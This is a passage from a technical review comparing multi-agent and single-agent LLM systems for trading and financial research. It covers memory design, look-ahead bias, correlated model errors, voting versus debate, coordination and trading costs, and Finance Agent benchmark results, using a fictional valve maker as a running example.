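Here $v$ is the item's initial importance, $t$ is its age, and $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that differs between analysts. If $\theta$ were 0.90 a day for news and 0.99 for annual reports, a news item would keep 4% of its importance after 30 days and an annual report 74%. The agent retrieves the five items with the highest combined scores for importance and relevance to the current question. If an item proves critical to a profitable trade, the system raises its importance by 5 points, so the agent is likely to see it again. This preserves useful evidence but could equally preserve evidence that happened to precede a lucky trade.

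HedgeAgents also retrieves five items, but only by how similar their text is to the current situation. An old case can therefore outrank a recent one, a weakness that Yu and colleagues criticise in FinAgent, which uses the same method. Each HedgeAgents specialist can draw on past market information, its own reflections on earlier trades, and general lessons from the experience-sharing conferences. Through these conferences, a lesson from a Bitcoin loss can reach the currency specialist. AlphaCrafter goes further and keeps one archive of factors, strategies and results that every agent can read. Sharing memory spreads useful lessons quickly, but Nguyen and Pham warn that it can spread errors just as quickly.

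### Dates and rules that can block an order

A memory or search tool can introduce look-ahead bias if it returns a document that was not yet public on the date of the decision. Suppose an agent must decide on 10 April whether to buy Orrin's shares. The company's accounts for the quarter to 31 March will not be published until May. If a database files them under March, the agent can read them weeks before any investor could. The search must therefore filter by publication date, not by the period a document covers.

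ContestTrade gives every tool the date of the decision and removes anything published later. If a tool fails twice, the agent continues without that evidence. AlphaCrafter hides the shares' names, which makes it harder for a model to recall from its training data what happened to a company. Xia and colleagues examined 80 trading systems and found that only 50 were reported to have divided their data chronologically.

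Rules also differ in whether they advise the agents or overrule them. In FinCon, the manager receives an alert to be careful but can still buy. In HedgeAgents, a sharp price move triggers a meeting rather than a sale. By contrast, ContestTrade gives no money to an agent with a negative predicted Sharpe ratio, whatever that agent recommends, and AlphaCrafter places no orders unless a strategy passes its backtest. The Japanese system cannot stay out of the market, because it buys and shorts a fixed number of shares every month.

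A blocking rule can sometimes replace a discussion. In the Orrin example, a rule limiting any company to 5% of the account would have halved the trader's proposed purchase, as the risk debate did, with almost no computation. But the rule would also have halved a purchase of the same size in a company with no unexplained stock of valves. Nguyen and Pham consider checks before execution the better choice for institutions, though a firm can use both a fixed limit and a discussion of cases below it.

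### Comparing the designs

Nguyen and Pham classify systems by their architecture (the overall arrangement of agents), coordination method, memory and tools. They applied this scheme to 12 multi-agent systems, including FinCon, HedgeAgents and ContestTrade. The scheme also suits the two newer designs.

| System | Architecture | Coordination | Memory | Tools and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinCon | Manager over analysts | Reports up, selected lessons down | Separate, fading at different rates | Risk alerts; optimiser sets weights |
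| HedgeAgents | Manager over asset specialists | Regular and emergency meetings | Past cases and shared lessons | 23 analysis tools; optimiser sets budgets |
| ContestTrade | Data team, then research team | Contests based on market results | Recent scores | Date-limited research tools; formula divides capital |
| AlphaCrafter | Pipeline of three stages | Program controls handovers | Shared archive | Backtests with pass marks |
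| *Toward Expert Investment Teams* | Three-level hierarchy | Scores and short reports passed up | None described | Ready-made indicators; fixed portfolio rule |

Each arrangement has its own weakness. According to Nguyen and Pham, the result in a hierarchy depends on how well the manager weighs conflicting reports. A pipeline is fast, but later stages do not correct earlier errors unless the designers add checks, as Yuan and colleagues did. Contests avoid pressure to agree but need a reliable way to score the contestants.

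Nguyen and Pham hope that researchers will use the classification to change one feature at a time. They hypothesise that the method of coordination matters more than the choice of underlying model, but say this still needs a controlled test. Such a test will be difficult for some designs because their features depend on one another. ContestTrade, for example, needs a record of past scores to run its contests. If an experimenter replaced the contests with a debate, the record would have no use, and the new system would differ in both coordination and memory.

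## Why might several agents decide better than one, and what does it cost?

Designers usually give one or more of five reasons for building a team of agents. The agents' errors may cancel out, and the agents can search in parallel. Separate contexts may keep details from getting lost, and specialised prompts may focus each agent on its own job. A second agent may also catch the first one's mistakes. All five can be true under the right conditions. Researchers have tested how often those conditions hold, mostly using mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions and forecasts of world events rather than trades.

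### Averaging and voting

Suppose five agents forecast next quarter's sales at Orrin Controls, a fictional valve maker, and each typically misses by $10 million. If their errors are unrelated, some forecasts will be too high and others too low, so the average will usually be closer to actual sales than a single forecast. But if all five agents rely on the same optimistic press release, they will miss in the same direction and averaging will not help.

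Let $s^2$ be the variance of each forecast's error and $r$ the correlation between any two agents' errors. The variance of the average combines $n$ variances with $n(n-1)$ covariances:

$$\frac{ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

With five forecasts and $r = 0$, the variance falls to 0.20 $s^2$, and the typical miss falls from $10 million to $4.5 million. With $r = 0.6$, the variance falls only to 0.68 $s^2$ and the typical miss to $8.2 million. More agents shrink only the second term, so even a thousand of them could not bring the typical miss below $7.7 million. Averaging $n$ correlated agents reduces the variance as much as averaging $n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent ones, so the five agents here are equivalent to about one and a half. Any bias that all the agents share adds to the error, and more agents don't reduce it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*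 (2026) applies the same formula to agents trading in one market, where the shared part of the error never cancels and can keep pushing prices the wrong way.

Voting works similarly. If five independent voters are each right 55% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.55^k\,0.45^{5-k} = 0.337 + 0.206 + 0.050 = 0.593$$

or about 59%. With 101 such voters it would be about 84%. Now suppose that on 60% of questions all five simply give one shared answer, and that they vote independently on the rest. The majority is then right 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 59.3% = 56.7% of the time, so most of the gain has gone.

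Voting can also make decisions worse, because it makes the model's usual answer even more likely, whether or not that answer is right. If five independent agents each have a 40% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

### How similar are the agents' errors?

Agents built on the same model share the gaps in its training data, and running the model again changes only the random choices in its output. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured the effect by asking teams of up to 30 agents for rough numerical estimates, using small models whose weights anyone can download. About 87% of the squared error came from biases that a model repeated each time it was given the same question. Averaging the agents' estimates could therefore remove at most about 13% of the squared error,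 and it reduced the typical error by only about 6%.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) found a similar result with a much stronger model, averaging ten independent forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, fell from 0.152 to 0.142, an improvement of 6.6%. Averaging ten forecasts whose errors had a correlation of 0.93 would produce an improvement of that size. Averaging improved consistency far more than accuracy. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and the squared discrepancy fell by 76%.

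Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

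*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about world events. By the formula above, averaging the three forecasts would cut the error variance by only 15%. The models are older and had no search tools. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster miss in the same direction, and averaging can't remove that shared error.

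Models also make correlated errors when they act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Investors therefore have reason to be cautious about a unanimous "buy" from a panel of models.

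Pairwise correlations can understate how often all models fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the rate that the correlations implied. That estimate rests on only 17 problems, but no vote among those models, however weighted, could have scored above 94.8% on this set.

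### Choosing different agents

When a team averages its forecasts $p_i$ of an outcome $y$, its squared error follows an exact rule:

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

The last term measures how much the members disagree. Suppose two agents give Orrin a 60% and an 80% chance of beating its sales target, and it does. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. The team's forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. This is lower than the members' average error, as it always is when members disagree, but higher than the better agent's error.

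The best addition to a team may be a model whose forecasts differ from the others', even if it is not the most accurate. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models, using 113 questions from a forecasting tournament. The best team took two forecasts from a specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but leaving it out reduced the team's accuracy the most because its forecasts were less like the others'. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made almost no difference. The researchers chose and scored the best team on the same questions, so its advantage would probably shrink on new ones.

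In other tests, mixing models did not beat the best single model. The average of four models in *ForecastGym* (2026) had a Brier score of 0.219, against 0.217 for the best single model and 0.176 for the market price. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a forecasting tournament on new ventures, a team of all 20 models did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. But in both tests, the best model was known only after the results were in. An investor who doesn't know in advance which model will do best might still prefer an average, to reduce the risk of relying on a bad one.

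### Searching in parallel

Of the five arguments, parallel search has the strongest mathematical case. If one agent has a 30% chance of finding a footnote that explains Orrin's unsold valves, the chance that at least one of five independent agents finds it is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%. The footnote is also easy to recognise once found.

A good forecast is hard to recognize, even when one of several agents has produced it. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a single agent's numerical estimate was within a factor of ten of the reference answer 32% of the time. With 30 agents, at least one estimate was that close 57% of the time, but the team's average was that close only 33% of the time. The procedure had no way to identify which estimate to trust. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, shows the same gap between the best answer and the combined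 one. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, less than the 90.5% of the best model.

Parallel search should therefore suit financial research better than trading. A reader can check a quotation against a filing immediately, but it may take months to find out which of five price targets was right, and even then the result will be partly luck.

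### Separate contexts and specialised prompts

Tran and Kiela give a mathematical reason to doubt that dividing up the reading helps. Let $C$ be everything a single agent can read, $M$ the messages that a team writes from it, and $Y$ the right answer. If $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

because a summary can't contain more evidence than its source. An ideal reader of the full material could write the same messages for itself and decide from those, so it could always do at least as well as the team.

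Real models are not ideal readers, so Tran and Kiela also compared a single agent with five kinds of team at equal token budgets, using questions that require linking several facts. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, while the best team design, a debate, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent and the best teams scored almost the same. The teams did better at 100 tokens, but that is too few for either to reason usefully.

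They then replaced 30% of the material's tokens with random ones, and the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% a team working in sequence overtook it. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent kept its lead. A long annual report is more like the second case, which weakens the argument that a single agent will be overwhelmed by detail. However, this experiment used only one fairly small model. The inequality also assumes that one agent can read everything, and a large enough set of filings won't fit in any context window.

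Agents that divide the evidence must pass on the parts that matter. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asked five agents to choose among four candidates. Every agent saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate and two of six others that favoured the right one. After a debate, the team chose correctly 18% of the time, compared with 8% for a vote without discussion and 25% for random guessing. A single agent with all the evidence was right 93% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. In 94% of cases, at least one agent failed to mention some of the evidence that it alone had been given. The test used a small model from 2024, and stronger ones may share more, but a manager agent such as FinCon's faces the same risk of missing evidence.

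Specialised prompts are an easy way to make agents differ. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of small models given identical or varied personas. With 16 agents voting on school mathematics problems, varied personas raised the score from 89.7% to 92.1%. The researchers report that two diverse agents can match 16 identical ones, but on these problems two agents that differed only in persona scored 87.3%, below the 89.7% for 16 identical agents. A persona changes what a model emphasises but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

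### A second agent as a checker

A checker is useful only if it tends to be right when the first agent is wrong. Suppose the two agents accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that both accept:

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

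If two agents check each claim, each accepts 20% of false claims, and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% do. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce that to 8.2%, but halving both agents' error rates at the original correlation would help more, reducing it to 4.2%.

One study paired 15 open-weight models and used simple classifiers to infer each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, choosing the second model from another family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The models judged the same fixed claims separately, so a checker that can open the source document might do better. For arithmetic, ordinary code is an even better checker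 because it isn't prone to the same errors as a language model.

### Does debate beat a vote?

Choi and colleagues, who credited most of debate's apparent gains to voting, also offer a possible explanation. In their mathematical model, each agent becomes more confident in an answer whenever another agent gives it. If every agent begins with 60% confidence in the right answer, the messages it receives will also favour that answer 60% of the time. Its confidence therefore stays at 60% on average, though it may rise or fall in a particular debate. The model is limited because it counts the agents' answers but does not account for their reasons, so it leaves out the case that designers hope for, in which one agent points to a fact that the others missed.

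Experiments provide little evidence that debate improves answers, at least among copies of one model. In Choi and colleagues' tests with a small Qwen model, extending the debate from two rounds to five lowered the average score from 73.8% to 70.5%. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) also found that accuracy fell with more rounds. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's scored 66.7% on hard general-knowledge questions, while agents that debated scored 60.7%. Some of the apparent benefit of debate may therefore come from having a second try.

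Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit covers 516 team configurations from nine studies. In 356 of them, the team failed to beat a baseline that used no more of the matched resources. The team beat a fair baseline in 51, and the other 109 were inconclusive. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so these proportions don't represent the whole literature. In his own experiment, a debate used as many tokens as about 22 single answers and scored 56.7%, while a vote of 16 used fewer tokens and scored 58.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. More worrying for investors, the debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five agents answering separately, which suggests that debate can remove disagreement that would have warned someone to be careful.

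In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), however, debate did slightly better than voting on average when both had the same computing limit, though many of its wins and losses cancelled out. *AgentBalance* (2025) chooses the underlying models before deciding which agents should talk to each other. At its smallest token budget, it scored 71.9% on a general-knowledge test, about ten points more than two rival team designs. This shows the benefit of a better team design, but not whether a team beats a single agent. Kim and colleagues found in their study of agent scaling that the effect of adding agents varies greatly between tasks.

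### Model calls and delay

Each agent adds at least one model call. In a full debate, every agent also reads every other agent's message, so three agents read six messages in total each round, and seven read 42. Nguyen and Pham estimate that a seven-agent system costs $0.50 to $2.00 per daily decision and that each round of debate takes one to three seconds.

Token counts don't include the time agents may spend waiting for one another. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that, in a competition on industrial maintenance, the multi-agent tasks took the longest even though they used only a moderate number of tokens. The single-agent tasks were different, so this result is weak evidence about which arrangement is faster at the same job.

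Nguyen and Pham warn that the price may move against the trader by 5 to 20 basis points during a two-round debate. That looks high for most shares. A share with daily volatility of 2% typically moves about 3 basis points during a six-second debate on a normal trading day, and the move is as likely to help the trader as to hurt unless other traders are acting on the same news. The delay could well lose money for a team reacting to an earnings announcement, but not for one that decides overnight.

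### The Coordination Breakeven Spread

Trading has its own cost. If buyers are offering $49.99 for an Orrin share and sellers are asking $50.01, the gap of two cents is the bid-ask spread, equal to 4 basis points. Nguyen and Pham propose a rule for deciding when a team's better decisions justify this cost. If coordination improves the prices at which the system buys and sells by $\Delta p$, then

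$$\text{CBS} = \frac{\Delta p}{2}$$

is the Coordination Breakeven Spread. The rule is to use the team only when the actual spread is below it. For an improvement of 6 basis points, the CBS is 3. By their estimates, large American companies have spreads of 1 to 2 basis points and would pass, while small companies have spreads of 10 to 50 and would fail. Orrin, at 4, would just fail.

The division by two comes from counting a purchase and later sale as costing two spreads, but on the usual definition they cost one. Someone who buys Orrin at $50.01 and immediately sells at $49.99 loses two cents, not four. With that correction, the threshold would be 6 basis points and Orrin would pass.

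A more serious problem with the rule is that a single agent also pays the spread. Suppose a single agent and a team would both buy Orrin today and sell it next month, and the spread has widened to 40 basis points. Before costs, the expected gain is 50 basis points for the single agent and 56 for the team, which has slightly better timing. After the spread, the gains are 10 and 16. The team is still 6 basis points ahead, as it would be at any spread, yet following the rule means using the single agent.

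The rule is right only when the trade would not otherwise happen. If the single agent would have left Orrin alone, and the team's discussion leads to a trade with an expected gain of 6 basis points, that trade makes 2 at a spread of 4 and loses 34 at a spread of 40. So the team should pay only for the trades it adds, and should get credit for those it prevents. Over a year, its advantage over the single agent is

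$$(G_T - G_S) - c\,(N_T - N_S) - \frac{B_T - B_S}{A}$$

where $G$ is the gain before costs as a fraction of the account, $N$ the number of times the system buys and sells the whole account, $c$ the cost of doing so once, $B$ the model bill and $A$ the size of the account. The subscripts stand for the team and the single agent.

The middle term can be large. If each turnover of the account costs 10 basis points, a team that turns it over 50 more times a year than a single agent must earn an extra 5 percentage points a year to match that agent. Nguyen and Pham put the total cost for systems that trade daily at 25 to 50 percentage points a year. A team whose risk agents often reject trades could do better on this term than a single agent, even if its forecasts were no better.

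### The same bill on two accounts

The last term depends mostly on the investor's wealth. Take the top of Nguyen and Pham's range, $2 per decision for a team, and suppose that a single agent costs $0.20. The team then costs an extra $1.80 each time. Over 252 trading days, or 52 weeks for the weekly case, the extra bill comes to:

| Decisions | Extra bill per year | Share of $10,000 | Share of $10 million |
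|---|---|---|---|
| One company, weekly | $94 | 0.9% | 0.0009% |
| One company, daily | $454 | 4.5% | 0.0045% |
| Twenty companies, daily | $9,072 | 91% | 0.09% |

For the $10 million account, even the largest bill is 9 basis points a year, which a small improvement in decisions would repay. The owner of the $10,000 account would need an extra 4.5 percentage points a year to justify daily discussion of a single company, and could not sensibly run the team on twenty companies. Cheaper models or less frequent decisions would lower the bill. But the owner of the large account may place orders big enough to move the price before the buying is finished, a cost that the owner of the small account mostly avoids.

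## Do teams beat one agent at financial research and forecasting?

The best evidence that a team can be worth its extra cost comes from research questions about companies. In a large comparison by Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, the best kind of team answered 63% of such questions correctly, while single agents answered 35%. But the teams took more steps than the single agents, and newer single agents score about as well as those teams did. There is less evidence on forecasting and on judging the tone of financial news.

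### Five ways to organise the same model

Kim and colleagues published their study in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. Each of its 260 configurations combines one model, one benchmark and one of five ways to organise the work:

- A single agent does the whole task in one loop.
- Three independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.
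- In a centralised team, a manager agent divides the task among three workers and combines their findings.
- In a decentralised team, three agents of equal rank debate for three rounds.
- A hybrid team has a manager, but its workers can also message each other.

They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

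The finance questions come from Finance Agent, a benchmark of entry-level analysts' work that the testing company Vals AI built with Stanford researchers, a large bank and industry experts. A typical question, from Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, is how the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024. An analyst would find the two annual reports, add up three months of purchases in each, and calculate that the number fell by 79%. Kim and colleagues used 50 questions, each of which typically takes an expert 15 to 30 minutes.

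| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions about companies | 0.349 | 0.631 (centralised) |
| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 0.629 | 0.664 (decentralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 0.318 | 0.347 (decentralised) |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 0.344 | 0.350 (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 0.522 | 0.511 (hybrid) |
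| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.346 (hybrid) |

Averaged over the models, a single agent got about 17 of the 50 finance questions right, and a centralised team got about 32. Decentralised and hybrid teams each got about 30 (scores of 0.609 and 0.604). Finance was the exception among the six benchmarks, though. Across all six, using a team lowered scores by an average of 0.3%.

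Independent agents scored roughly 0.55 on the finance questions, about 57% more than a single agent. They exchanged no messages, yet they achieved about 70% of the centralised team's gain. Most of that team's improvement seems to come from having three agents look for the answer, with the manager adding the rest. Some of the improvement may also come from the marking, because an answer that joins three attempts together has three chances to contain the right figure. The experiment did not include a vote among several runs of the single agent, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

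### Why parallel search helps with company research

Judging from the logs, teams may have done well on these questions because they divided the research. In one example, a single agent searched the web for news of a merger and found only superficial results. It then skimmed company filings and spent its next five turns following one lead after another. A centralised team assigned the news and regulation to one worker, the filings to a second and the effects on the business to a third, and the manager then combined their findings.

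Many of the questions analysts ask are easy to divide this way. To compare the revenue growth of five technology companies, a team can give each company to a different agent. The agents don't need each other's results, and each reports only a few numbers, so little information is lost between them. In Liu's credit-memo test, by contrast, the single agent already had the whole memo, so there was nothing to search for.

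Kim and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' communication reduced their uncertainty. They sampled ten lines of reasoning before the agents coordinated and ten afterwards, and used the predicted chances of success to calculate

$$\Delta I = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\text{variance before}}{\text{variance after}}$$

On finance questions that the team answered correctly, the average was 1.4 bits, meaning the variance fell to about a seventh of its starting value. On questions it got wrong, the average was 0.4 bits, and the variance fell only to about 57% of its starting value. Greater certainty accompanied greater accuracy in this case, though agents can become more certain without becoming more accurate.

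Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, a benchmark whose tasks don't divide well. Hybrid teams scored 0.346, decentralised teams 0.332, centralised teams 0.282 and independent teams 0.170. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks in the crafting grid and made the item. The centralised team needed only the agent that did the crafting, but it also assigned one to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

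Some financial work has the same step-by-step structure. An analyst who values a company by its future cash flows must forecast sales before profits, and profits before cash. Changing the sales forecast changes both later forecasts, so three agents cannot simply take one step each. The gain on Finance Agent may not extend to tasks like this.

The logs also bear on which agents should run on the best model. TradingAgents uses cheaper models to fetch and summarise data and stronger ones for analysis and decisions. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues compared centralised teams that had a strong manager and weak workers with teams that had the reverse. Teams with strong workers did better with all three companies' models, by 2 percentage points for OpenAI's and 5 for Google's and Anthropic's. These differences are small for a test of 100 questions, but they are consistent. If the hard part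 is finding the evidence, a strong manager cannot make up for workers that miss it.

### What "matched compute" meant

Kim and colleagues say their comparison matched compute, but they define this in ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, they describe an equal limit on total iterations, with the single agent getting more rounds because it works alone. In others, they describe an equal budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per attempt. Yet in the appendix, the single agent is limited to 10 iterations, while a decentralised team can take 27. A centralised team can take 45, from five rounds in which three workers take up to three iterations each, and that excludes the manager's own work.

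The study also reports that centralised teams had an "overhead" of 285%. This figure follows from the average number of turns $T$ that each arrangement took over all the benchmarks:

$$\frac{T_{\text{team}} - T_{\text{single}}}{T_{\text{single}}} = \frac{27.7 - 7.2}{7.2} = 2.85$$

The centralised team took nearly four times as many turns as the single agent. They could still have used the same number of reasoning tokens if the team's turns were much shorter, about 170 tokens each instead of 670. But the study also reports that single agents had 67.7 successes per thousand tokens and centralised teams had 21.5. Since their average success rates over the six benchmarks were almost the same, these figures suggest that the teams used about three times as many tokens.

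The team's better result on finance questions counts as a gain under *PACE*'s rule for fair comparisons if reasoning tokens are the resource that matters and the experimenters did match them. If turns or total tokens matter, the result is inconclusive because the team used more.

The limit of 10 iterations may have hurt the single agent on finance questions in particular. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, a harder version of the benchmark, includes records of two single agents building a cash-flow valuation. Claude Opus 4.7 took 12 turns and passed most of the checks, while the smaller GPT 5.4 Nano took 34 and failed most of them. A limit of 10 would have stopped both before they finished.

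Single agents may also have been capable of higher scores in 2025. The news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, scored 48.3% on the original benchmark at an average cost of $3.69 per answer. The comparison is rough because the average of 0.349 in Kim and colleagues' test includes several weaker models, and the two tests used different questions and software. Still, a fairer test would have given the single agent 45 iterations. That might have closed part of the 28-point gap, though probably not all of it.

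### Two measures of error amplification

The study uses two measures of error amplification, which can give opposite results. Its error amplification figure of 17.2 for independent agents does not mean that they make 17 times as many mistakes.

The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, so a value above 1 means that the team fails more often. For centralised teams on the finance questions, it is

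$$\frac{1 - 0.631}{1 - 0.349} = \frac{0.369}{0.651} = 0.57$$

or 43% fewer failures. For independent agents, it is about 0.69. On PlanCraft, the same calculation gives 1.66 for centralised teams and 1.92 for independent ones. Kim and colleagues put the measure at about 1.1 to 1.3 in general, a range that conceals how much the tasks differ. On the finance questions it could never reach 17, because a single agent already failed 65% of them. Even a team that failed every question would score only 1 ÷ 0.651 = 1.54.

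The researchers estimated the figure of 17.2 from the tokens in the agents' logs. They describe it as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents. The measure is 1.0 for a single agent, 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 17.2 for independent ones.

These numbers are hard to interpret. The study gives no formula for them and applies one value per arrangement to all six benchmarks, so 17.2 is not specific to financial work. Independent agents also have the highest value, which is odd because they don't coordinate and the study records no coordination failures for them. Trace-level amplification did not help predict scores once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.658). For an investor choosing a design, the task-level figure of 0.57 is more useful.

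In the study's breakdown of errors, managers were better at catching missing facts than wrong numbers. Agents working alone left out a fact they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. The rate of numerical errors larger than 5%, caused by rounding or mistaken units, fell less, from 21–24% for agents working alone to 18.3% for centralised teams, and it rose to 26.4% in hybrid teams. Numerical errors matter in finance because a single wrong number can spoil an otherwise sound answer.

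### Do better models need a team?

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent scores more than about 45%. The figure comes from a regression, a statistical model that predicts a configuration's score from features such as the number of tools and the number of agents. If $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average, the predicted effect of a larger team is proportional to

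$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

This reaches zero at $P = 0.17$, which the researchers convert to a score of about 45%. Above that score, the model predicts that adding agents makes the result worse.

Tests on newer models fit this pattern. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 0.45 alone and 0.48 in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 0.36 to 0.50, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 0.34 to 0.48. The best teams scored within 0.02 of each other, so GPT-5.2, which had the highest score alone, gained the least.

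The exact threshold is much less certain. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark are not independent. When the researchers allowed for this, the p-value for the term that produces the threshold rose from 0.004 to 0.105, which is no longer significant by the usual standard. The positive relationship between the single agent's score and the overall score remained significant. This means that teams tend to do well on the tasks that one agent does well on, but it does not show that they stop helping.

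The rule also matched 94% of cases on the two computing benchmarks, but each score on those benchmarks comes from only 20 tasks. A team will probably beat a single agent that scored low partly through bad luck and fall short of one that scored high partly through good luck, so chance alone would produce some of the pattern.

OpenAI's models may be an exception within finance itself. The study reports that centralised teams raised their score from 0.465, already above the threshold, to 0.79. But the scores it gives for the three companies' centralised teams average 0.72, well above the overall average of 0.631. Each company supplied three models, so the two averages would match if all the figures were plain averages. At least some of them must not be, so this exception is uncertain too.

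Single agents have since scored well above 45%. In May 2026, Vals AI reported that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.37% on version 1.1 of the benchmark, and four other models scored above 60%. A single agent could therefore match the previous year's average centralised team, though on an updated set of questions.

Version 2 is harder. It allows less numerical error and gives no credit to an answer that gets any essential fact wrong. In the final results, dated 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.40%, and 56 of the 81 models scored above 45%. Vals AI has since replaced this version with version 2.1.

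If the 45% rule holds, most of these models would gain nothing from a team on the average question. The threshold does not transfer exactly, since version 2 gives partial credit and has different questions. Regardless of the rule, these models cannot repeat the 80.8% gain of 2025, because improving a score of 65.40% by that proportion would give 118%.

Newer single agents also have some of the advantages that once required a team. According to Vals AI, stronger models make several tool calls in the same turn, so they can look things up in parallel without dividing the task among agents. The test software stores the documents they fetch in a database, which the models can query without keeping every page in context. The best models spend much of their effort on calculation after finding the right source, while weaker ones make more searches that don't lead to a correct answer. A team that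 mainly improves search would therefore address a problem that the best models have partly solved.

There is still room for improvement in particular kinds of work:

| Type of question | Best single model's score |
|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | 84.8% |
| Adjustments to reported figures | 60.5% |
| Comparing companies' valuations | 52.0% |
| Past mergers and acquisitions | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | 34.5% |

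Comparing companies seems well suited to a team because each agent can take a different company. Financial modelling has the lowest single-agent score and so the most room for improvement, but that doesn't justify using a team if the work can't be divided. Modelling often involves a long chain of dependent steps, as PlanCraft does.

Any new test should also include repeated runs of a cheap model. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 60.60% on version 2 at $0.77 per question, while the leader, Gemini 4 Argon, cost $4.38. Five runs of Muse Spark would cost $3.85 per question, less than one run of Gemini. When the answer is a number, it would be easy to take the most common of the five answers, and a team that costs more than the five runs should have to beat that result.

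### Judging the tone of financial news

*Enhancing Investment Analysis* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024), presented at a conference that November, studied how agents can work together to analyse financial reports. It came out before any of the models in that experiment, and the models of that time were much weaker, so such work is now mainly of historical interest.

Other early work concerns sentiment, meaning whether a text is good or bad news for a company. This can be hard to judge because the same sentence can be good news for one company and bad news for another, as in "Orrin is taking customers from its rival." Sarcasm and statements about the past can also mislead a model.

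Heterogeneous agent discussion (HAD), a system from 2024, assigns each common type of mistake to a different agent. *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) describes five agents, which deal with mood, rhetoric, dependency, aspect and reference, and a shared discussion of their outputs that produces the verdict. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (2024) reports that the design improved accuracy on several datasets. The design is sensible because the agents look for different things rather than just having different job titles. But five agents also do more work than one, which may explain some of the improvement.

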